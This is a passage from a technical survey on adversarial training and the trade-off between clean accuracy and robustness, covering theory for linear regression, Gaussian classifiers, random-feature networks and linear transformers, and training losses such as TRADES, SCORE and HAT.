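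As the amount of data grows, the clean risk added by adversarial training at a budget of 0.5 settles at 0.23, whereas the added clean error vanishes in the noiseless linear model of Raghunathan and colleagues. Results on CIFAR-10 have so far looked more like their model, but the datasets used in those experiments may be too small to reveal a persistent increase like the one here.

### Small budgets that change nothing

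A linear model with more dimensions than training examples can usually interpolate, meaning it fits every training target exactly. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved that adversarial training interpolates for every budget below some positive threshold. Of all the weight vectors that fit the data exactly, it selects the one with the smallest dual norm. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the squared error, approaches an exact fit only as λ goes to zero.

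A single example shows why the switch is sudden. Suppose an input of length 2 has a target of 1. The best weights point along the input. If their length is b, the loss before squaring is |1 − 2b| + εb. This is smallest at b = 1/2, which fits the target exactly, when ε is below 2, and at b = 0 when ε is above 2.

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, found the exact threshold for any number of examples. Suppose the model fits everything and we consider allowing a small error t on example i. That example's loss before squaring rises by t. In return, the weights can be a little smaller. If ρ_i is the rate at which the smallest possible norm changes with target i, the norm falls by |ρ_i|t, which saves ε|ρ_i|t on each of the n examples. Allowing the error pays only if nε|ρ_i| is more than 1, so the model keeps fitting everything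 as long as

ε ≤ 1 / ( n · max over i of |ρ_i| ).

Below the threshold, changing the training budget does not change the model, so its clean and robust risks stay the same. Something close to this happens in the first row of the table above, where κ = 0.5 and the budget is 0.5. The limiting solution there still fits about 87% of the training examples exactly, which is why adversarial training hardly changes either risk.

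At the other extreme, adversarial training against an ℓ2 attack returns zero weights exactly when ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖₂/‖y‖₁. In the Gaussian example, this ratio approaches 0.89 as κ grows, which is also the budget at which zero becomes the most robust predictor.

The 2022 paper also tests the methods on real data, predicting a trait of wheat plants from their genomes with 252 plants for training. With 16,000 genetic features, the training error under adversarial training dropped abruptly to almost zero as the budget fell, while for ridge regression it declined slowly. Adversarial training at its best budget predicted new plants only about as well as the corresponding minimum-norm interpolator, so it had lost most of its benefit to clean accuracy as a regulariser.

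### The double-descent peak moves

For ordinary least squares with a fixed number of examples, clean risk follows a double descent curve as the model gains parameters. It falls, rises to a peak at κ = 1, where the model can only just interpolate, and then falls again.

Javanmard and colleagues find the same pattern under adversarial training, but the location of the peak depends on the training budget. With a small budget, the peak stays near κ = 1. As the budget grows, it shifts to larger values of d/n, so the model needs more parameters per example before its risk starts to fall again.

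The interpolation threshold is a likely reason. In simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues with 60 examples, the threshold budget rose with the number of features. At a fixed budget, a model therefore starts to interpolate only once it has enough features to push the threshold above that budget. A larger budget requires more features, so if the peak still occurs where interpolation begins, it must also move toward more features.

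These curves do not show whether larger models are better, because a linear model gains parameters only when its inputs gain dimensions, which also changes the learning problem. Even without an attack, the lowest clean risk in this setting occurs with fewer parameters than examples, unlike in many neural networks.

### Larger models with random features

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, separate the size of the model from the dimension of the input. They study two-layer networks with fixed random weights in the first layer. Training adjusts only the N second-layer weights, so N can grow while the data stay the same. The targets are again a linear function of Gaussian inputs plus noise, but now ‖θ₀‖ = 1 and neither the noise nor the risks are divided by d.

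The hidden units are ReLUs, so the worst attack no longer has an exact formula. But an attack of bounded length changes each unit's input by at most ε, and the few units near their switching point contribute almost nothing in the limit. The rest of the network behaves like a linear function. The increase in the residual is also nearly the same for almost every example. Hassani and Javanmard show that replacing the nonlinear part of each hidden unit with independent Gaussian noise leaves the limiting risks unchanged. This makes the features Gaussian, so the convex Gaussian min-max theorem applies again.

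The largest networks have the lowest risk without an attack, but often not with one. In one set of results with three examples per dimension and no noise, the robust risk for budgets up to 0.5 is lowest at a finite N larger than n, then rises as the network grows. The peak again moves to larger N/n as the budget increases. With a budget of 0.1 and much more data, the lowest robust risk can occur in networks with fewer parameters than examples.

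For budgets of 1 or more, the adversarially trained network, whatever its size, has a higher robust risk than a predictor that always outputs zero. These budgets are large, since a budget of 1 lets the attacker shift an input by a full standard deviation in the direction that determines the target. With a noise variance of 0.5, the formula for linear predictors implies that none of them beats the zero predictor once the budget exceeds 1.02. Training on finite data fails to produce the zero predictor or something close to it.

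The result does not contradict Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, which applies only to models that fit noisy training data closely. Hassani and Javanmard point out that a robust model may do better by fitting the data less closely, and may then not need the extra parameters.

It is doubtful that this fully carries over to image networks. In the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, larger networks were slightly more robust when they were also trained on additional images. Those networks learn all their layers, whereas the random first layer in the theory's model cannot adapt to the attack. The theory shows that more parameters can hurt robustness even when they improve clean performance, but not that they usually do.

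### Interpolation can hurt without noise

A model that fits noisy targets exactly also learns the noise, which is a reason not to interpolate. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) study linear regression with noiseless targets ⟨x, θ₀⟩, where ‖θ₀‖ = 1. The attacker can only move inputs at right angles to θ₀, which never changes the correct target, so θ₀ has zero clean risk and zero robust risk. The paper compares ridge regression with the smallest-norm interpolating weights, both without adversarial training.

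The error in the weights has two parts. Let P be the squared error along θ₀ and O the squared length of the weights at right angles to it. Clean risk is P + O, and

robust risk = P + (1 + ε²)·O + 2√(2/π)·ε·√( O·(P + O) ).

Clean risk weights the two errors, O and P, equally. Robust risk gives O extra weight because the attacker can exploit only O. A ridge penalty reduces O but increases P by more, so it raises clean risk but can still lower robust risk.

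With five dimensions per example and ε = 0.4, their limiting formulas give the interpolator a clean risk of 0.80 and a robust risk of 1.05. Always predicting zero would make both risks 1. A well-chosen ridge penalty lowers the robust risk to 0.98 but raises the clean risk to about 0.88. The trade-off is between the two estimators rather than inherent in the data, because with κ above 1 least squares would recover θ₀ exactly and both risks would be zero.

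The result offers one explanation for the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues observed. Gradient descent on the ordinary squared loss converges to the interpolating weights with the smallest norm, and stopping it early acts much like a ridge penalty. Donhauser and colleagues also found that early stopping made small neural networks more robust on a cleaned-up task of distinguishing the digits 1 and 3. The regression theorem does not cover adversarial training, which Rice and colleagues used, but a related theorem in the same paper as the regression theorem covers adversarially trained linear classifiers.

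All of these results concern particular estimators, but Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, show that no interpolating estimator is robust when the targets are noisy and the true function is smooth but otherwise unrestricted. Without an attack, interpolation need not slow learning. An estimator can follow a good smooth fit everywhere except at the training points, where it jumps to the noisy targets. New inputs almost never land on those points, but an attacker can move an input onto a nearby one and make the estimator output its noisy target.

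Every interpolating estimator therefore has extra robust risk, on the order of the largest squared noise among the training points within the attacker's reach. More data put more points within reach, so the robust risk of even the best interpolating estimator can rise with the size of the training set. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. An estimator that fits the data loosely enough avoids this extra risk.

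This mechanism requires training points close to the test inputs, and images are usually too far apart. According to the distances Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, an attacker with the usual perturbation budget can't reach a training image of another class from any test image. Jumps confined to single training points therefore cannot explain why CIFAR-10 networks are fragile. These distances do not rule out that fitting a wrong label also distorts a network's predictions over a much wider region.

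## Exact accuracies for linear classifiers on Gaussian data

With unlimited data, the trade-off in the regression model concerned only the length of the weight vector. A linear classifier's predictions do not depend on that length, so the effect of adversarial training on classification must be calculated separately. In *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) calculate it for a two-class Gaussian mixture in the proportional limit.

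Each input is yμ plus standard normal noise. The length V of μ stays fixed as n and d grow, so even the Bayes classifier makes mistakes. Its accuracy is Φ(V), or 84.1% for V = 1, the value used in the examples below. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem again reduces training to a problem with a few unknown numbers. Solving it gives the length of the learned weights, their component along μ and their dual norm, and the accuracy formulas for a Gaussian mixture need only these three quantities. In simulations with 400 dimensions, the accuracies of classifiers trained by gradient descent were very close to the predictions.

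### Robust separability

A training set is robustly separable if some weight vector w satisfies

y_i⟨w, x_i⟩ − ε‖w‖_q > 0 for every example i.

In other words, some linear classifier labels every training example correctly under every allowed perturbation. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that this depends on a sharp threshold κ*. If the sampling ratio κ is below κ*, the data are almost certainly robustly separable, and if it is above κ*, they almost certainly are not. For ℓ2 attacks with budget ε = ε₀V, the threshold is

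κ* = 1 / min over t of E[ ( (ε₀√(1 + t²) − t)·V + √(1 + t²)·g )₊² ],

where g is a standard normal variable and (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero.

Suppose a weight vector has a component t along μ and a perpendicular component of length 1. If the weights were unrelated to the noise in the training examples, the expression in the formula's large brackets would be a random example's shortfall, meaning the amount by which it fails to survive the attack. But the learner can choose the perpendicular component to fit the noise. This component has about d free directions, enough to cancel shortfalls whose squares add up to about d. A robust fit therefore exists if n times the expected squared shortfall is less than d.

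For V = 1, the threshold is 3.70 examples per dimension without an attack, 1.51 at a budget of 0.5 and 0.72 at a budget of 1. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, that is about 11,400, 4,600 and 2,200 examples. At a budget of 1, an attacker can make the two classes indistinguishable, so no classifier has a robust accuracy above 50% on new data. A linear classifier can still fit about 2,200 training examples with perfect robust accuracy, so a robust fit to the training set is little evidence of robustness on new data.

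### Why gradient descent maximises the margin

When the data are robustly separable, multiplying a separating w by a large number multiplies every attacked margin by the same number. The logistic loss then approaches zero but never reaches it, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the weights. Once they are long, the examples with the smallest attacked margins account for almost all of the remaining loss, and each step mainly enlarges those margins. The direction of the weights converges to that of the solution of

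minimise ‖w‖₂² subject to y_i⟨w, x_i⟩ − ε‖w‖_q ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose smallest attacked margin is largest relative to the ℓ2 length of its weights.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi also apply this result to the hinge loss, which is doubtful because the hinge loss is exactly zero once every attacked margin reaches 1, so gradient descent can stop before it finds the maximum-margin direction. A very small ridge penalty avoids the problem. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis use one in their calculations in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2020).

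If the data are not robustly separable, the loss has a minimum at a finite weight vector, and gradient descent can find it because the problem is convex.

### ℓ2 attacks: no effect, then an improvement

Below the threshold, adversarial training against an ℓ2 attack does not change the classifier. The attack subtracts ε‖w‖₂ from every margin, which is the same amount for all weight vectors of a given length, so the same direction maximizes the smallest margin with or without the attack. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy against any fixed test attack therefore stay constant. This argument does not use the Gaussian assumption, so it holds for any robustly separable dataset.

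Above the threshold, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that ℓ2 training raises clean accuracy at every sampling ratio they plot. The reason becomes clear at large budgets. The term ε‖w‖₂ shrinks the weights, and when they are short, a smooth loss is almost linear in the margin. Training then comes down to maximising

⟨w, m⟩ − ε‖w‖₂, where m is the average of y_i·x_i.

The best direction is that of m, so the learned classifier approaches simple averaging, which is the best way to estimate μ when no direction is special. Once ε exceeds the length of m, √(V² + 1/κ), the weights become zero and the classifier can no longer make predictions.

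The limiting formulas give these values for V = 1:

| κ | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Budget at which robust separability ends | Clean accuracy just before the weights vanish | Budget at which the weights vanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.0% | 1.29 | 71.8% | 1.73 |
| 1 | 70.2% | 0.77 | 76.0% | 1.41 |
| 2 | 71.8% | 0.33 | 79.3% | 1.22 |

At κ = 2, clean accuracy stays at 71.8% up to an attack budget of 0.33 and then rises towards 79.3%. Too much shrinkage raised clean risk in regression, but it doesn't lower clean accuracy here, because a linear classifier's accuracy depends only on the direction of its weight vector. Averaging also reaches 79.3%, without using attacks in training, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that it is slightly more robust than adversarial training under ℓ2 attacks.

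### ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks

An ℓ∞ attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin, and this amount depends on the direction of w as well as its length. Among vectors of equal length, those with a few large weights have a smaller ℓ1 norm than those with many small ones. In the simulations, the coordinates of μ are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d, so the signal is spread over many features. ℓ∞ training lowers clean accuracy in the separable regime, most likely because it concentrates the weights on a few features and so matches μ poorly. If μ itself had only a few large coordinates, the same effect could raise clean accuracy.

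Above the threshold, ℓ∞ training first raises clean accuracy and then lowers it as the budget grows. At small budgets, shrinkage mainly reduces the fit to noise, as under ℓ2. At larger budgets, training also removes weak but useful features. Just before the weights reach zero, almost all the weight is on the feature with the largest average, which carries very little information about the class.

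Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy with unlimited data, when it recovers the soft-thresholded mean that Dobriban and colleagues identified as the most robust linear classifier. With a budget of 0.5/√d, half the typical size of a coordinate of μ, clean accuracy falls from 84.1% to 83.0% and robust accuracy rises from 72.6% to 74.1%. With a budget of 1/√d, clean accuracy falls from 84.1% to 79.3% and robust accuracy rises from 58.0% to 65.1%.

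Under an ℓ1 attack, the dual norm is the size of the largest weight, so training favours weights of equal size, which also fit a mean with unequal coordinates poorly. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that, as with ℓ∞, clean accuracy falls in the separable regime, while outside it accuracy rises and then falls. The final fall is milder than for ℓ∞. Just before the weights vanish, they keep the sign of every feature's average and lose only the differences in size. With unlimited data, such a classifier still has 78.7% clean accuracy.

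Averaging cannot replace adversarial training under these norms. For every κ, adversarial training is more robust than averaging once the ℓ∞ budget is large enough. Under ℓ1 attacks, the robust accuracy of averaging tends to zero as the dimension grows, because its largest weight keeps growing relative to its other weights.

### Sample size and the choice of loss

More data improves both clean and robust accuracy in this model. Taheri and colleagues trained linear classifiers with the hinge loss under ℓ∞ attacks and found that both errors fall steadily as κ grows. Neither error shows the double-descent peak seen in regression with squared loss, which occurs when matching the noisy targets requires weights with a very large norm. The hinge loss only requires large enough margins, and the norm of the weights does not affect the predicted class. But Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi cite earlier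 work that found double descent in linear classifiers, without an attack, when the classifier was trained on only some of the relevant features.

Taheri and colleagues find that the effect of the training budget on clean accuracy depends on the amount of data. When κ is very small, the budget makes almost no difference. A small budget raises clean accuracy at moderate κ and lowers it at very large κ. The result at very small κ is consistent with the loss in the separable regime. The margins a classifier can reach grow roughly as 1/√κ when data are scarce, so a fixed budget eventually becomes too small to matter.

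For test budgets of 0.5/√d and 0.9/√d, Taheri and colleagues find that the training budget with the lowest robust error is typically larger than the test budget, especially when data are scarce. The best training budget falls as κ grows. For ℓ2 attacks with unlimited data, they prove that every training budget from 0 to 1 reaches the lowest possible robust error for any test budget in the same range.

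### Directions that are free to defend

Real features differ in how much they vary and how easily an attacker can change them. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, represent these differences with a block feature model. The inputs now form a single Gaussian cloud centred at zero, and the label is the sign of ⟨θ₀, x⟩, possibly with noise. The features fall into blocks, and each block has four properties:

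- the variance of its features;
- the typical size of the true weights θ₀ on them;
- how far the attacker can move them;
- how strongly the training procedure protects them.

The last two can differ because the defender chooses the shape of the training perturbations separately. A block's usefulness is its average contribution to the correct margin, and its robustness is what remains of that contribution after the worst attack.

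With only one block, the training budget stops mattering when data are plentiful. Clean and robust error then differ from those of ordinary training by at most a constant divided by κ. θ₀ is the only special direction, so every training budget leads to the same direction. In this model, the trade-off therefore persists with plentiful data only if features differ from one another.

Whether a defence costs clean accuracy depends on how the attacked directions relate to θ₀. Consider three independent standard normal features, with the label equal to the sign of x₁ + x₂. If an attacker can change only x₃, the learner can give it zero weight and lose nothing. If the attacker can instead change x₂ by up to 0.5, there is a real choice:

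| Weight on x₂ (x₁ has weight 1) | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| 0.5 | 10.2% | 11.1% | 21.4% |
| 0 | 25.0% | 0% | 25.0% |

Tanner and colleagues find both patterns in the full model with plentiful data. When the attack is strongest perpendicular to θ₀, a large enough training budget removes the boundary error, so robust error falls to clean error. When the attack is strongest along θ₀, robust error is lowest at an intermediate budget, because the classifier loses too much of the signal at larger ones.

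When two blocks of features are equally useful but only one is robust, protecting the non-robust block more strongly lowers boundary error but raises clean error, and their sum can rise or fall. Protecting all features equally works well because the same perturbation does more damage to features with small margins, so most of the protection already goes to them.

Adversarial training in this model is not equivalent to an ℓ2 penalty. Even when Tanner and colleagues chose the ℓ2 penalty that gave the lowest clean error at each training budget, clean error still depended on the budget. They show that for small budgets, adversarial training behaves approximately like ordinary training with two added penalties, one proportional to a norm of the weights and the other to its square. This norm depends on the shape of the training perturbations.

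### Matching the regulariser to the attack

The Rademacher bounds of Awasthi and colleagues suggested penalising the dual norm of the weights. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) test this idea in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* by calculating the exact errors. The data are again a single Gaussian cloud with labels from a linear rule. They add a penalty λ‖w‖_r^r to adversarial training and choose the best λ for each case.

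Against ℓ∞ attacks, the dual-norm penalty is ℓ1, which gives a lower robust error than an ℓ2 penalty mainly when data are scarce and the attack is strong. At κ = 1, the best exponent r falls smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack budget grows, so the best penalty for intermediate attacks lies between ℓ2 and ℓ1. The dual-norm penalty also gave the lowest robust error against attacks that can move inputs further in some directions than in others.

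The ℓ1 penalty does better because its boundary error tends to zero as κ does, unlike the boundary error with ℓ2 or ℓ3 penalties. The advantage is limited, because clean error approaches 50% with so few examples. The ℓ1-penalized classifier is then close to guessing, although attacks do not make it worse.

### Transformers that learn a Gaussian mixture from examples

The models so far learn one task at a time. In in-context learning, a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, infers a new task from labelled examples in its input, without changing its parameters. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a simplified transformer without the softmax function that normally scales its attention weights. Each task is a random rotation of the same Gaussian mixture, which has mean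 μ and covariance Σ. The transformer receives N unperturbed labelled examples and classifies one more input, which an attacker can move by a fixed ℓ2 distance ε.

Before the rotation, the best weights for clean accuracy are Σ⁻¹μ. The best weights under attack are

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ ≥ 0 solves τ·‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε.

The extra τ makes the classifier give less weight to features that are reliable only because they vary little, since an attacker can shift those as easily as any others.

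A transformer can compute these weights layer by layer. With many examples, one layer can produce a multiple of μ, and each further layer can add a term with one more factor of Σ. Let r be the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ in whose eigenspaces μ has a nonzero component. The robust weights are a linear combination of μ, Σμ, …, Σ^(r−1)μ, and Kumano proves that r layers are enough. After adversarial training on T tasks, the transformer's robust error on a new task is within O(1/√T + 1/N) of the lowest possible value.

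Clean accuracy depends on r. With unlimited tasks and examples, Kumano proves that the adversarially trained transformer

- reaches the best possible clean accuracy if r = 1;
- falls short of it by a fixed amount if r is 2 or more and ε is positive.

If r = 1, Σ only rescales μ, so the clean and robust weights point in the same direction. Otherwise, adding τ changes the ratios between the weights. Suppose two features both have mean 1, with variances 1 and 0.25, and ε is about 0.75. The best clean weights are (1, 4), which give 98.7% clean and 80.6% robust accuracy. The best robust weights are (1, 2), which give 98.3% clean and 82.7% robust accuracy. If the variances were equal, the best clean and robust weights would both be (1, 1).

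Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi extend their formulas to features with unequal variances, but only if Σ rescales μ without changing its direction. This is exactly the case r = 1, so by the theorem, their extension excludes the distributions for which the conflict between accuracy and robustness under ℓ2 attacks remains even with unlimited data.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with the usual softmax on two-class image tasks and tested them on classes they had not seen. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%, about the same as the variation between runs, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. These results confirm that robustness can transfer to new image classes, usually with some loss of clean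 accuracy. The experiments do not test the condition on r, because the images are not Gaussian and the tasks are not rotations of one another.

### Known budgets, Gaussian inputs and networks

All these results assume that the defender knows the attacker's norm, and most assume that the defender knows the budget too. The norm matters most, since averaging defends very well against ℓ2 attacks on the mixture but very poorly against ℓ1 attacks. In Kumano's model, the budget used in training fixes τ, so when r is at least 2, a transformer trained for one budget is not optimal for another.

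The Gaussian assumption may be less restrictive than it seems. In simulations by Taheri and colleagues, the formulas also worked for other distributions without heavy tails. Tanner and colleagues report that protecting different features had similar effects on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

The linearity assumption is harder to relax. An ℓ2 attack lowers a linear classifier's margin by the same amount on every input. In a deep network, the reduction varies between inputs and depends on all the layers, so adversarial training can change the classifier even when it already fits the training set robustly. Xiao and colleagues' VGG-19 network lost clean accuracy despite an almost perfect robust fit. Linear classifiers do the same under ℓ∞ attacks in the separable regime, but several other explanations of the trade-off also predict this loss.

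The dependence on sample size has better support, because Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training of neural networks went from raising clean accuracy to lowering it as the training set grew.

Evidence from neural networks is mixed on whether matching the regulariser to the attack helps. An ℓ1 penalty helped to narrow the robust generalization gap in Yin and colleagues' MNIST experiments but had no advantage over early stopping in Rice and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 networks may be outside the regime where the penalty matters. A penalty on individual weights also does not control a deep network's sensitivity to ℓ∞ perturbations as it does a linear classifier's.

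## Training losses that balance clean and robust accuracy

If the training procedure causes part of the drop in clean accuracy, a better loss function should recover that part with the same data and network. Plain adversarial training penalises errors only on attacked images, so it offers no direct control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy. TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues, adds such a control, and several later methods build on it.

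### Deriving TRADES from the two kinds of error

Robust error is clean error plus boundary error. Gradient descent can't minimise either directly, because both are counts of mistakes and so change in jumps. Zhang and colleagues replace each with a smooth upper bound. They consider two-class problems in which the sign of a score f(x) is the prediction, and they use a surrogate loss φ of the margin y·f(x).

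For the clean error, φ has to be classification-calibrated. Take an input that is positive with probability η, where η is not 1/2. A calibrated loss makes the best score with the wrong sign strictly worse, on average, than the best score with the right sign. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all have this property. Each comes with an increasing function ψ that converts excess loss into a limit on excess clean error:

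clean error − lowest possible clean error ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − lowest possible R_φ ),

where R_φ is the average surrogate loss. For the hinge loss ψ(t) = t, so an excess loss of 0.02 allows at most 2 extra points of clean error. For the exponential loss ψ(t) = 1 − √(1 − t²), and the same excess allows almost 20 points.

An input adds to the boundary error only if some allowed x′ has a score of the opposite sign, so that f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0. These losses are at least 1 at zero and below, which gives

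boundary error ≤ E[ max over allowed x′ of φ( f(x)·f(x′)/λ ) ]

for any λ > 0. The label has dropped out of this term. The sum of the two bounds limits how far robust error can exceed the lowest possible clean error.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the combined bound is tight in a worst-case sense. For any level of excess robust error, they can construct a distribution, a classifier and a λ that bring the two sides arbitrarily close, so no smaller bound of this form holds for all distributions. The proof gives little information about how close the two sides are on real images. When they separated the digits 1 and 3 in MNIST, the two sides differed by less than 0.007, which they take as confirmation that the bound is tight. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the true value.

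### The algorithm and its weight β

With more than two classes, the training loss becomes

cross-entropy( f(x), y ) + β · max over allowed x′ of KL( f(x), f(x′) ).

The KL divergence is zero when two sets of class probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The weight β is 1/λ. The function ψ⁻¹ has disappeared, and Zhang and colleagues rely on the choice of β to make up for it. Each training step on a batch of images then works as follows:

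1. Copy each image and add a tiny amount of random noise. Without the noise the two predictions would agree exactly, the gradient would be zero and the attack could not start.
2. Take several PGD steps (ten on CIFAR-10) that push the prediction on the copy away from the prediction on the original, staying within the budget.
3. Update the network to lower the ordinary loss on the original plus β times the difference between the two predictions.

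Plain adversarial training compares the prediction on the attacked image with the label, while TRADES compares it with the network's own prediction on the clean image. β is the weight TRADES gives to this comparison. On the striped interval, a β close to zero leads to the Bayes classifier, and a very large β leads to the constant classifier.

Zhang and colleagues varied β for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 and a 20-step PGD attack:

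| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 58.9% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 63.6% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 64.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 65.8% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

The clean accuracy lost per point of robust accuracy gained rises steeply along the curve. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 gains 11 points of robust accuracy and loses less than 2 points of clean accuracy, while going from 3 to 5 gains 1 point and loses 2. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, going from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

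The sweep can also be used to test other methods. A new loss with higher clean and lower robust accuracy than one of these rows may only be equivalent to a different row. To show that the old procedure lost accuracy unnecessarily, the new loss has to improve on the whole curve, with the baseline tuned in the same way. TRADES itself did not fully pass this test. With a wide network and β = 1, it had higher clean accuracy (88.6% against 87.3%) and robust accuracy (49.1% against 47.0%) than the network of Mądry and colleagues, but Rice and colleagues later showed that early stopping had given TRADES an unfair advantage in robust accuracy.

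### SCORE: letting predictions change with the image

Suppose an image shows a cat with probability 0.9, and a small perturbation turns it into another possible image, which shows a cat with probability 0.7. Robust training on the first image pushes the classifier to predict 0.9 for both images, while robust training on the second pushes it to predict 0.7 for both. No classifier can meet both targets, and predicting the true probability for each image would not meet either one.

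Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the trade-off on this demand for constant predictions. Let p(x) stand for the true class probabilities at x, and let D measure the difference between two sets of probabilities. They replace the usual robust loss with a self-consistent robust error, or SCORE:

usual loss: E[ max over allowed x′ of D( p(x), f(x′) ) ]

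SCORE: E[ max over allowed x′ of D( p(x′), f(x′) ) ]

The true probabilities have a SCORE of exactly zero, so being accurate and being robust no longer conflict.

Nobody knows p(x′), so nobody can minimise SCORE directly. But if D obeys the triangle inequality, then

|usual loss − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual loss + C,

where C is the average of the largest change in p within the budget. Lowering the usual loss therefore helps at first, because it lowers the upper limit. Once the usual loss falls below C, lowering it further raises the lower limit, and at zero the SCORE is exactly C. Pang and colleagues suggest this as an explanation of robust overfitting, without calling it conclusive. In their one-dimensional simulation, SCORE did start to rise at about the point where the usual loss reached C.

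The KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so Pang and colleagues replace it with the squared difference between the probabilities, for which they prove a similar bound. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with β = 6, this raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 81.5% to 83.5%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 49.1% to 49.4%. They tuned the learning rate for each loss but used only one β, which may not give the same strength of penalty under both losses.

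In a second experiment, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with the squared loss and a million generated images reached 88.6% clean and 60.9% robust accuracy at β = 3, but only 86.6% and 60.8% at β = 6. Rebuffi and colleagues had reported 86.0% and 60.7% for the same architecture with the KL divergence. About three quarters of the gain in clean accuracy over that result thus came from lowering β, and a fair comparison would lower it for the KL divergence too.

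SCORE changes the training loss but not the measure of robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely class never changes within the perturbation budget. This amounts to the margin condition of Suggala and colleagues, under which the distribution forces no trade-off. The assumption fails on the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, where SCORE does not remove the trade-off. Pang and colleagues also accept that a trade-off can remain when training data are scarce.

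### HAT and margins that are larger than necessary

Adversarial training can also push the decision boundary further from an image than the budget requires, which lowers accuracy on images on the other side. To address this, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli proposed helper-based adversarial training (HAT) in 2022. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes HAT as a variation of TRADES with one more term. If δ is the perturbation that the attack finds for an image x, the helper example is x + 2δ, which can lie well outside the budget. According to *HALO* (2025), the helper example's label is the class that an ordinary, non-robust network assigns to x + δ.

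When that class differs from the true one, the network has to predict the true label at x + δ and a different label at x + 2δ, so the boundary has to pass between the two points instead of moving ever further out.

According to *HALO*, HAT achieves a better trade-off than TRADES at a similar robust accuracy. The figures in *Robust Alignment* for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 roughly agree, with 59.2% clean and 23.8% robust accuracy for HAT, compared with 55.4% and 24.5% for TRADES. This is a larger gain in clean accuracy per point of robust accuracy lost than any step in the β sweep of Zhang and colleagues, although that sweep used an easier dataset. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) added helper examples to existing remedies for robust overfitting, which tend to lower clean accuracy. Clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy did not fall,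 as one would expect if helper examples improve the trade-off curve itself.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, also think that adversarial training is too strict, but specifically on hard images. They tracked the 10,000 hardest training images in CIFAR-10. Just after a cut in the learning rate, the network began to fit the attacked versions of these images, and its robust accuracy on test images began to fall. They conclude that the network was memorising the hard images, and they soften each image's label in proportion to its difficulty. This mainly remedies lost robustness rather than lost clean accuracy.

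### Gradients that point in opposite directions

Another way to balance the two goals is to minimise a weighted average of the clean loss and the adversarial loss. Each update then follows a weighted average of two gradients, g_c for the clean loss and g_a for the adversarial loss. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, argue that these gradients often oppose each other and that averaging them leaves the network stuck at a poor compromise. They measure the conflict as

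‖g_c‖ · ‖g_a‖ · (1 − cos of the angle between them)

and prove an upper limit on it that grows with the square of the budget. In a logistic regression on two MNIST digits, the measured conflict grew at almost that rate.

The method sets a target γ, such as 0.8, for the cosine between the gradients g_c and g_a. If their cosine is already above γ, the update uses g_c alone. Otherwise, it adds just enough of g_c to g_a for the sum to have a cosine of γ with g_c. For example, let g_c = (1, 0) and g_a = (−0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of −0.6. Plain averaging gives the short step (0.2, 0.4). The method instead adds 1.67 times g_c to g_a, which gives (1.07, 0.8) and a cosine of 0.8 with g_c.

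The rule amounts to a weighted sum whose weight on the clean loss changes from step to step. If the gradients are exactly opposite, no small step lowers both losses, and the formula gives a step of zero. Xue and colleagues use this case to argue that their method avoids getting stuck, but a step of zero means that it does get stuck.

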